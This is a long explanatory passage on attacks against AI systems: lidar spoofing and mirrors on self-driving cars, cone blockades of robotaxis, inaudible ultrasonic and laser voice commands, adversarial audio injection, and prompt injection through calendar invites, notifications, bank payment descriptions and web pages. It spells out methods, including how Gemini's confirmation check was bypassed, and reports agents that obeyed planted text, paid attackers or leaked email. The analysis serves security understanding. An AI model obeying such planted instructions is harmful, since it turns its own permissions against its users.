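In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors that cost about $60 to hide a real object from a car's lidar and to create false ones. They first parked a car 4 metres from a traffic cone and stood a mirror measuring 60 by 40 centimetres in between. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four angles they tested. To create false objects, they drove towards an array of mirror tiles at 8 km/h. Two tiles produced a thin scatter of false points, and six produced a dense cluster about the size of a vehicle. At an angle of 30 degrees, the false object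 appeared suddenly and briefly at close range, while at 60 degrees it appeared early and persisted. In a further test, false objects of this kind triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware.

Fingerprinting should not help against a mirror, because the light that comes back is the sensor's own and has the right gap. But a mirror big enough to hide an obstacle has to stand in the open in front of it, and it hides the obstacle only from certain positions. A parked car is also the easiest target. The trials with false objects are more realistic, though 8 km/h is still only a jogging pace.

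Many self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are, which is called localisation. The software compares the current scan with a stored map or earlier scans and looks for the position where they fit best. Nagata and colleagues attacked this step. Erasing part of the view at random does little harm, because the rest of the scan is usually enough for a good fit. A vehicle on a street with buildings on all sides can lose much of its view and still locate itself, but in open ground the fit may depend on a few landmarks that all lie in one direction.

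They therefore devised a score for each point on a route. The score depends on the direction in which the vehicle's position is least firmly fixed, how much each dot in the scan helps to fix it in that direction, and whether the important dots lie close enough together for one laser device to cover them. An operator could use the same score to find weak spots on a bus route. In physical trials at a place chosen this way, three common localisation programs misjudged the vehicle's position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. An error of 0.29 metres is enough for a vehicle to touch the lane line on a local road. The researchers assumed, however, that the vehicle found its position by LiDAR alone, without satellite positioning or motion sensors, and that the attacker knew its route in advance.

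### What the other sensors change

That assumption matters for all the attacks described so far. Self-driving cars commonly combine LiDAR with cameras and radar, an approach called sensor fusion. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues trace how an attack on a sensor could lead to a collision. For LiDAR spoofing that removes an object, they include the condition that LiDAR must dominate the fusion. If the camera and radar still detect a pedestrian and the car gives their data enough weight, erasing the pedestrian from the point cloud does not change how the car responds.

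How much protection several sensors give depends on how the car resolves disagreements between them, and no rule is best in all conditions against both hidden obstacles and false ones. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who has fooled only the LiDAR can't hide a pedestrian, but he can stop the car with a false wall. If the car brakes only when two of its three sensors agree, the false wall fails too. But at night, when the camera may detect little, braking for a real pedestrian then depends on both the LiDAR and the radar, and the attacker has to defeat only one of them.

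Sato and colleagues doubt that sensor fusion is a sufficient defence at present, because highly automated vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and researchers have fooled the other sensors too. Putting several LiDARs on one car may not help much either, since engineers tend to assign each a separate area to avoid interference. They cite the crash with the dummy as evidence for the first point, but that vehicle was detecting objects by LiDAR, so we can't tell from the test what difference a second kind of sensor would have made.

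They also suggest a simpler defence. High-frequency removal leaves conspicuous noise in the point cloud, and a car could slow down when it detects that noise. This would probably prevent the worst outcome, but it would also let anyone who can create noise in the sensor slow the car down, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic.

### Cones on the bonnet

People already hold up robotaxis with traffic cones. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters began placing cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which then stayed where they were. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, an article in The Independent, that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that it must not pass. The car could never get past a cone on its own bonnet by moving, because the cone would move with it.

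A man in Denver has used the method more persistently. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering driverless rides there in September 2026. In November the Denver Post reported, citing police documents, that a man had been stopping his Toyota Corolla in front of the cars, setting out cones around them and throwing eggs. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator told police about roughly 30 recorded incidents with the same suspect. His motive is unknown. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the Corolla's registration can be traced to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor, but this is weak evidence of a motive.

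Cuthbertson puts Waymo's cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, while Tangermann and Jalopnik put them at about $2,000 in total. These figures can't both be right for all 30 incidents, since even $800 per vehicle would total $24,000. Waymo also lost the use of the cars while it had them cleaned.

Waymo sought charges in seven cases, but the district attorney's office declined, calling it a civil matter. A spokesman said the office did not believe there had been a crime without damage. That decision may not be final, since Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that officials were still looking into it in early December. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors did charge a man who, they allege, jumped onto a Waymo and put a cone on its sensors. However, CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports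 that the charges are for vandalism, and the complaint also describes damaged tyres, a damaged mirror and a caved-in windscreen, so a person who only puts down a cone and walks away may risk very little.

### Caution as an attack surface

In these incidents the car correctly detects a cone and follows a sensible rule about cones. The attack therefore works against the whole system without fooling the model, the reverse of most results with stickers on signs. Better perception would not prevent the attack and might make it more reliable.

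Relaxing the rule is also unattractive, because a car that pushed past cones would eventually drive into real roadworks. Software could perhaps learn that roadworks do not appear on a car's bonnet, or around a stationary car within a minute. Even then, the car should stay put while a stranger is walking about in front of it. A human driver can shout, reverse or get out and move the cone. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, and it becomes easier to immobilise as its makers take more care to avoid collisions.

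The methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | What the attacker needs | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Laser that erases objects | About $13,700 of equipment, as built by Sato and colleagues | Hid a pedestrian from a sensor at 60 km/h; made a self-driving vehicle hit a dummy at 5 km/h |
| Laser that adds a false wall | The same equipment, and a target with an older sensor | Stopped a self-driving vehicle travelling at 15 km/h |
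| Laser against localisation | A roadside laser device and knowledge of the route | Position errors above 4.2 metres in vehicles that relied on LiDAR alone |
| Mirrors | About $60 | Hid a cone from a parked car; triggered emergency braking in a test vehicle |
| Traffic cones | A few cones and, in Denver, a car to block the road | Stopped robotaxis in public service about 30 times in one city |

Money is one of the smaller obstacles to the laser attack. The device accounts for only $2,300 of the total, and the most expensive item, a $6,700 signal generator, can be replaced for a few hundred dollars. The larger obstacles are the skill to build and aim the device, access to a test road, and the risk that the target has a sensor or a fusion rule that defeats the attack. An attacker with cones faces none of these and can see at once whether the attack has worked.

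Sato and colleagues foresee an attacker who wants to damage the reputation of self-driving services and would prefer a laser to throwing rocks because it targets the technology itself. Cones do that too, and news viewers would understand a picture of a car stuck behind a cone more easily than one of a disturbed point cloud. But a cone can't make a moving car fail to detect a person. Someone who wanted to cause a death and make it look like a fault in the car would have a reason to take the extra trouble of using a laser, but none of the trials or news reports describes such a person.

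## Hidden voice commands to speakers and phones

Smart speakers and phones listen for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and treat the speech that follows as a command. Most smart speakers accept commands from any voice that reaches the microphone. Researchers have found several ways to give a command without the owner noticing. Attacks using ultrasound or laser light exploit the microphone and work regardless of the software behind it. A newer method targets the speech model by altering an ordinary recording so that the model recognizes a command in it.

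### Ultrasound that becomes speech inside the microphone

Few people can hear frequencies above 20 kHz, and a phone's circuits filter them out before any software receives the recording. The attack works because the microphone distorts the sound slightly before the filter acts. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound s(t). A real one adds a little of the square:

output = A × s(t) + B × s(t)²

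The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the command. If m(t) is the waveform of the spoken command and ω sets the pitch of the carrier, the sound in the air is

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(ωt)

All its energy lies close to the carrier's frequency, so nobody hears it. But cos²(ωt) equals ½(1 + cos(2ωt)), so the squared part of the output is

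B × s(t)² = ½B × (1 + m(t))² × (1 + cos(2ωt))

The filter removes everything near the carrier's frequency and near twice that frequency. This leaves

B × (½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²)

The ½ is a constant voltage and makes no sound. The middle term is the command, back at its original audible frequencies. The last term is distortion, which stays small if the attacker varies the carrier only slightly. If m(t) never exceeds 0.2, the distortion never exceeds 0.02, a tenth of the command's peak. The software then receives a recording of the spoken command, although nobody in the room heard it.

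In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested silent ultrasonic commands on 16 device models, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo speaker and an Audi car. Each accepted a silent wake word, a silent command such as calling a number or switching to airplane mode, or both. The range depended on the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 centimetres and an iPhone 7 Plus from 18, although both ran Apple's assistant, Siri. An iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake word, and only from 2 centimetres. The conditions favoured an attacker, since the researchers used a laboratory signal generator and a special ultrasonic loudspeaker, with the microphone facing it. A parallel project, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reached more than three metres with an Android phone and more than two with an Echo.

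The formula suggests that the range is so short because the recovered command weakens with the square of the distance. If the carrier arrives with amplitude a, the recovered command has a strength of B × a² × m(t). In open air, amplitude is inversely proportional to distance, so at twice the distance ordinary speech is half as strong but the hidden command is only a quarter as strong, and at ten times the distance the command is a hundredth as strong. Turning up the volume helps only up to a point, because a loudspeaker driven hard distorts the signal in the same way as the microphone and makes the command audible. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier team's attempt to avoid this by dividing the signal among 61 loudspeakers, which achieved a range of 7.6 metres in open space.

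### Letting the victim's own loudspeaker do it

An attacker who has to bring special equipment within two metres of a phone could often pick up the phone instead. An ordinary phone can't usually replace the equipment, because most phones handle at most 48,000 audio samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to half that number, 24 kHz. Many of the devices that Zhang and colleagues tested responded best to carrier frequencies above 24 kHz.

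Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, lowered the signal to between 16 and 20 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play. A video or conference call can therefore carry the command, and the attacker can be anywhere. The victim's own loudspeaker plays the command to the microphone of the same device or of another device nearby. UCCS Communique's *Uncovering the unheard*, a university statement, reports that the researchers tested 17 devices and that an attacker needs to imitate the owner's voice for Siri, whereas the other assistants accepted any voice. According to TechSpot's *New ultrasonic attacks can issue malicious commands to voice assistants*, Siri was fully vulnerable to the version in which a device attacks itself and keeps its reply silent.

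The lower frequencies have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues avoided the band just below 20 kHz because children can hear it, and because the filter lets a carrier in that band through, which garbles the command. Consumer loudspeakers are also weak and uneven above 17 kHz, and compressed audio formats often discard the highest frequencies.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, compensated for the garbling by measuring how microphones distort such signals and reshaping the sound in advance. This let them send long prompts, where earlier teams had sent short commands. They used the channel for jailbreaks, wordings that get a language model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. In the standard test, an ordinary loudspeaker played the signal to an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away in a quiet room, at 36 to 38 decibels. The highest non-refusal rates were 94% for GLM-4-Air,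 a Chinese commercial model, and 78% for xAI's Grok-4.

Distance barely mattered within the range tested. Grok-4's rate fell only from 78% at one metre to 76% at four. With office, street or restaurant noise, it was still 76% at 60 decibels and within a few points of that at 50. But the iPhone only made the recording. GLM-4-Air and Grok-4 received text that an Alibaba transcription service had produced from it. An assistant on a real phone would first have to accept a wake word. A jailbreak also gains an attacker little on someone else's phone, since he can try the same wording on his own account. Ling and colleagues argue that the channel could carry other commands too, which seems plausible because it carries any speech.

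In a listening test, 32 people tried to distinguish background noise containing a hidden prompt from the same noise without one. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The youngest listener was 21, so the test doesn't show whether children would notice the prompt.

Ling and colleagues also found a problem for defenders. One proposed defence looks for traces of the carrier in the recording, but two of their three recording devices had already filtered those frequencies out, so the software in such a device receives the command without that evidence of its source.

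### Laser light on the microphone

An attacker can send a voice command with light instead of sound. The microphones in phones and smart speakers have a tiny membrane and a chip behind a small opening. Sugawara and colleagues shone a laser into this opening and varied the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone produced the same signal as if someone had spoken.

The researchers opened a microphone to find out why it responded to light. Light on the chip created a current that the circuit processed as a signal from the membrane, and less than a tenth of a milliwatt was enough to overload the circuit. After they covered the chip with opaque resin, light on the chip had no effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They think the light makes the membrane vibrate.

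In November 2019, Sugawara and colleagues reported that their attack worked on all 17 devices they tested. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. The range for phones was shorter even at 60 milliwatts, reaching 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for the two Android phones.

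In the corridor, the target stood on a tripod with its microphone facing the laser. In a more realistic trial, the team used a 5-milliwatt laser in a bell tower to give a command to a Google Home on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away, through closed double glazing and in windy weather. They needed a telephoto lens, a geared tripod head and a telescope to aim the spot at the microphone.

A speaker stays still, so aiming a laser at it is much easier than following the sensor on a moving robotaxi. But the attacker needs a clear view of the microphone, and an owner can prevent the attack by moving the speaker away from the window. Manufacturers could also counter it cheaply by making devices reject commands that only one microphone picks up. Each device in the tests had several microphones, and the laser hit only one, while speech in a room reaches all of them.

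### Recordings that give orders to the model

Some newer assistants feed sound directly into a language model, without transcribing it first. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) describes an attack on such models called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording of speech, music or background sound. When a user asks about the recording, the model begins its answer with the attacker's instruction and then follows it as if the user had given it.

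The attacker can't know what the user will ask, so the altered sound has to work with many requests. Chen and colleagues optimised each recording over 100 requests and tested it on 100 others, much as the stop-sign stickers were optimised over many views. The team also steered the model's attention, the internal weighting of different parts of its input, towards the recording and away from the user's words. They hid the changes by making them resemble the faint echo of a room, which sounds more natural than added noise.

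Chen and colleagues tested 13 openly available models. Attacks that didn't involve misusing tools, such as making a model refuse a request or pass on a malicious link, had average success rates of 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of attack. One model, SpeechGPT, was much more resistant, at 15% to 42%. Three of the models could use tools such as web search and email, and attacks that misused those tools had average success rates of 79% to 96%, which is the range they give for the whole study. The 79% is the average for a command to read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker, which succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox-v5, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

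Preparing a one-minute recording took 32 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors. A ten-minute recording took 107 minutes, and success fell from 97% to 58% because the altered 15 seconds made up a much smaller share of the sound. Altering 30 seconds raised success to 89%. The calculation requires the model's weights, so an attacker can prepare a recording directly only for a model whose maker has released them.

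Some companies sell services built on open models, and this gives the attacker a way in. Chen and colleagues sent recordings to three commercial models, one offered through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and two by the French company Mistral AI:

| Commercial model | Model used to prepare the recordings | Success, by type of attack | Unauthorised use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | The open version | 53–98% | 58% |
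| Mistral's Voxtral Mini | The open version | 52–97% | 65% |
| Mistral's Voxtral Small | Voxtral Mini | 14–65% | 41% |

These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because the team sent only recordings that had already worked on its own computers. The drop in the last row is probably more informative. Voxtral Small processes sound in the same way as Voxtral Mini but has a different language model, and that was enough to weaken the attack considerably. A company's model should be even harder to attack this way if its weights are secret and it shares no parts with an open model.

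Microsoft replied that the study tested its model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", according to Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. The company said that in practice developers build models into applications, and that it offers them tools for adding further protection. Mistral didn't respond. Microsoft's objection is partly fair, since Chen and colleagues tested no phone or smart speaker and list this among the study's limitations. But Microsoft's approach leaves further protection to each developer, and some will not add any.

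The recordings may also be easier to notice than the paper's title implies. The experiments had no human listeners, so the evidence that people would miss the changes comes from computed measures of sound quality. Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a copy that had an ordinary echo. A listener who knows the original song might notice the echo, though probably few would suspect an attack.

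The simpler defences did badly. Having a model check its own answers against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless recordings. If one recording in a thousand were malicious, the check would wrongly flag about 40 others and usually miss the malicious one. Inspecting the model's attention caught 93% of attacks, but this fell to 69% when the attacker knew of the defence and adjusted to it.

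### Why an unheard command has been worth so little

Unlike most of the stickers on road signs, the ultrasound and laser attacks worked on many commercial products, but criminals don't seem to use them. WeLiveSecurity (2023), the news site of the security company ESET, found no reports of anyone exploiting the 2023 near-ultrasonic attack, even for pranks, and no well-documented case involving any of these methods has become public since. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, as with road signs, but the methods also gave criminals little to steal.

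Voice matching is meant to restrict a phone to its owner's voice, but other voices can pass the check. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others, of which 35 could wake it. Three years later, Sugawara and colleagues found that Apple's and Google's phones checked only the wake word, so a different voice could speak the rest of the command. They found a matching voice for each of their four phones and tablets among 18 English voices in an online text-to-speech tool. Manufacturers may have tightened these checks since then.

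The owner may notice an attack when the assistant confirms a call or purchase aloud, but the attacker can first tell it to turn down the volume, which on some devices goes to zero. A spoken security code protects better if the maker limits the number of guesses. Alexa allowed three guesses, but one popular smart lock, used through Google's assistant, had no limit. Sugawara and colleagues wrote a program that tried every four-digit code on it aloud. At 13 seconds per attempt, trying all 10,000 codes takes about 36 hours.

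The largest obstacle was probably how little assistants could do. In 2017 a silent command could place a call or open a website. By 2020 it could open some garage doors without a code and unlock a Tesla linked to the assistant, but the car wouldn't start without its key nearby. A burglar would have to be at the house to use an open door, where he could break a window instead. Information was even harder to steal, because the assistant spoke its answers into the victim's room. Sugawara and colleagues concede that a car's location is of little use to an attacker who can't hear the assistant read it aloud.

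An assistant that sends messages removes that obstacle. In the calendar attack, the same tools that find the information also deliver it, and the attacker can be in another country. Attacks could do more harm if the assistant could also make payments. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a speech model with a planted backdoor altered transcripts so that AI agents would move money when one particular person spoke. Asking the user to confirm is much more important with such assistants. The confirmation should appear on a screen, because an attacker who can inject a command may also be able to inject a "yes".

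Attackers will not necessarily prefer hidden sound as assistants become more capable. They can reach the same assistants with written instructions, which need no loudspeaker or signal processing. Fadilpašić (2026) discusses one example, instructions placed in phone notifications, in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*.

Criminals who use synthetic speech mostly aim it at people. A fraudster clones the voice of a relative or a manager from a recording, calls the victim and asks for an urgent payment. He doesn't have to get past a microphone, a wake word or a model, and he can call from any distance. A victim who believes him also enters the passwords and approves the bank's security checks.

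## Instructions hidden in what an AI assistant reads

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes a sentence and leaves it where a language model will read it, for example in an email, a web page or a calendar entry, on an object in front of a camera, or inside malware that an AI scanner inspects. The attacker needs no laser or optimised pattern. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, used the technique harmlessly in an online exam question about the Industrial Revolution. In white text that students could not see, he asked any AI reading the question to add something irrelevant about Madagascar. According to Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), 32 of 35 students handed in answers that mentioned Madagascar. This was not a controlled experiment, but it is hard to explain that many mentions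 unless most of the class had given the question to a chatbot.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the email the user wants summarised as one sequence, and it predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more weight than others. Like any learned rule, this weighting sometimes fails, and no separate mechanism prevents a sentence in the email from affecting what the model does.

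Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text a visitor typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as fully as they fixed SQL injection.

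Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not solve the problem, because users often want an assistant to act on what it reads. "Please reply by Friday" is an instruction from a third party, and a good assistant should take it into account. The model has to judge which instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

Almost any field that a stranger can fill in may carry hidden instructions. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security company, Blue41, ran on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester transferred €0.02 to a customer's account and put an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised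 phishing message. The customer would have had good reason to trust the message because it appeared in the bank's own app.

### From a calendar entry to a lamp

Planted text can affect a physical device. Suppose a friend wants to turn on Anna's living-room lamp as a joke.

1. The friend sends Anna a calendar invitation. Its title contains a request to turn on the lamp the next time Anna says thank you.
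2. Anna's calendar adds the event automatically.
3. Anna asks her assistant what she is doing this week. The assistant's main model passes the question to a calendar component, which returns the titles of her events.
4. The titles, including the request, become part of the conversation that the main model reads.
5. Anna says thank you. The main model decides what to do next on the basis of the whole conversation, and it calls the tool that controls her lights.

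The friend never had access to Anna's account or her lamp, but the assistant did, and it used its own permissions to carry out the instructions in the friend's text. Some assistants block a calendar component from starting another component directly. The planted text avoids this block by delaying the action until Anna's next message, when the main model, which is allowed to start any component, takes its next turn.

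In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this method on Google's Gemini assistants. They sent invitations, emails and shared documents to their own accounts, then asked the assistant ordinary questions about them. When the user thanked it, Gemini opened a connected window, switched on a boiler, turned on the lights, or started a Zoom call that streamed video from the phone. Other invitations made it delete an event or send the titles of six meetings to a server the researchers controlled. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides the Zoom attack into the stages of a conventional hack and finds no reconnaissance stage, so the attacker did not have to explore the system before acting.

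Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. They took the impact from the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. For the likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Most scenarios scored 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge (the attacker needs the victim's email address), 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user has to do:

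(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Any average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The researchers then estimated how far a set of defences would reduce each risk.

| Scenario | Risk | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive messages, boiler, lights, locating the user | High | Low |
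| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, are rated high or worse. The paper gives 73%, probably because its summary lists the video attack twice, once for each way of delivering it. Two of the scenarios have less evidence than the others. The researchers took the disinformation scenario from an earlier blog post, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

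The word "likely" can also mislead, because all six scores measure how easy an attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out. Two equally easy attacks get the same score even if only one is profitable, so the ratings are best read as evidence that the obstacles are low.

The attacks still faced some obstacles. A user can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders, although this does not stop an attacker the user knows, such as a jealous spouse or a colleague. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

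The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google deployed defences before they published in August. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect injected instructions and stricter handling of links. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, but the attacks had opened a real window through a product in public use, although the researchers were the only victims.

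### A "yes" to the wrong question

Nassi and colleagues expected the proposed defences to lower the average likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would have made the attacks "moderately likely" and returned the six worst scenarios to a high rating. The estimate assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of processors, expertise in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation.

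SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, used trial and error to find a way round the defences Google had deployed. It reported the method to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement about those defences. This suggests that the researchers' estimate was optimistic, but does not refute it, because Google may not have deployed everything they proposed.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack in which the planted text arrived in a notification from a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack, so anyone who could message the phone could send it. Gemini refused every time the text instructed it to open a window when the user next said "thanks". But it complied if it had just asked whether to open the window and the user said yes. SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared the user's latest reply with the assistant's latest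 question.

The attacker therefore had to make Gemini ask for permission without the user noticing. In one version, Gemini asked the question in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. In another, it put the question in the text of an on-screen link, which it does not read aloud, and asked aloud whether the user was still there. If a driver answered "yes" to the spoken question, the software treated that as permission to open the window.

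This restored nearly all the earlier attacks and made some new ones possible. SafeBreach stored a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task that read out recent messages every evening at eight. It also made Gemini attribute an invented message to a real contact, without knowing the contact's name beforehand. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped these attacks.

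The problem extends beyond Google. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a single email could make it leak confidential information. Infostart explains that the victim only had to ask Copilot something that led it to consult the email, without clicking a link or opening an attachment. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome.

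### What people plant on web pages

These were all tests, but people other than researchers also plant instructions for AI. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for phrases typical of such instructions and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. They also used two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by purpose, and some had more than one.

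| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and the main targets were programs that collect web content in bulk. Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that copy their pages, and the owners would probably call the injections self-defence. Only the last two rows resemble attacks on an assistant's user, and the figure in the last row is tiny.

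The injections also seldom work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which shows the model that a sentence comes from a comment or a hidden field, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google searched the same public archive, which adds two to three billion pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, such as an invisible request that the assistant change its tone, as well as advice on how AI should summarize a page, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI readers away. The few attempts at theft were crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and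 February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages. The archive also omits most social media.

Security companies describe the same kind of material in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, puts 14.2% of detected attempts in its most serious category, data destruction. One was a hidden comment telling the AI to delete its database. Unit 42 grades an injection by the damage it would do if a model obeyed. Google found similar commands to delete a user's files, but thinks they are unlikely to succeed and that most come from people experimenting or joking. Both can be right, because a command written as a joke can still be disastrous if a model obeys it.

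Counting injections is also awkward because a careless scan could include warnings against them. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

### Favourable reviews, job offers and memories

Many of the people who try to influence an AI are not criminals and just want a good review, a job or a customer. Unit 42 cites press reports from July 2025 that scientists had hidden text in their papers asking AI reviewers for positive reviews. It classes these cases, like "hire me" prompts in CVs, as low-impact or anecdotal. It is hard to establish whether such text has ever changed a decision, because a reviewer who praises a paper might have liked it anyway, and employers who use software to sort applications do not usually publish the scores.

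Khodayari and colleagues found 48 prompts that promoted job candidates, on 23 sites. The practice is surely more common than this, since most applicants send their CVs directly to employers rather than posting them on the open web. Some employers also hide instructions in application forms to expose candidates who let an AI fill them in, much as Gibson's question exposed his students.

Companies have gone further and tried to influence what assistants remember. Many assistants store facts about their user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in emails over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies that were designed to alter this memory. The prompts were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which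 asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

This counts as use in the wild because the visitors had not agreed to it. It is also deceptive, although Microsoft found that every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for making such buttons was already available, marketed as a way to make a site more visible in AI answers.

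Microsoft does not show that the prompts harmed anyone. Its examples of harm, such as a business that collapses after its assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. It reports that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own Copilot. But a biased recommendation leaves no obvious trace, so a user who bought worse accounting software because of one would probably never find out.

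### Attempts at theft

Some people do plant text to make money. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it, which the seller had labelled by technique. Unit 42 says this is the first injection it has seen that was meant to get past an AI ad checker, but it knows of no confirmed case in which one succeeded against a checker in use.

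Another hidden instruction tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 found it on two websites, and researchers at the security company Forcepoint described a very similar one in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Forcepoint's researcher, who thinks the exact amount and steps prove it was meant for immediate use in an attack. This argument is weak, since someone writing the instruction as a joke could also name an exact sum. The two companies may also have found the same text, so adding their counts could count it twice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that the people behind them share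 tools.

The clearest criminal attempt came to light in the summer of 2026, when Zscaler, another security company, found a fake documentation page for a Python software library. The page told human readers to buy a licence key and gave AI agents hidden, step-by-step instructions for paying about $3 in cryptocurrency. The attackers had also manipulated search results so that agents looking for help with a coding error would find the page. Zscaler built its own agent with a payment tool and tested it with 26 models. Four paid, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Meta's Llama, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

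The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the sum requested on the page, so there is no evidence that a real agent paid. A second site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency-tracking service, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the real one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that two models rated the imitation as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

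Criminals seem increasingly interested in this kind of attack. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing tools to attack AI agents this way. So far, the public evidence includes many attempts, a few of them serious, but no well-documented theft from an ordinary user.

### Why so many people have tried it

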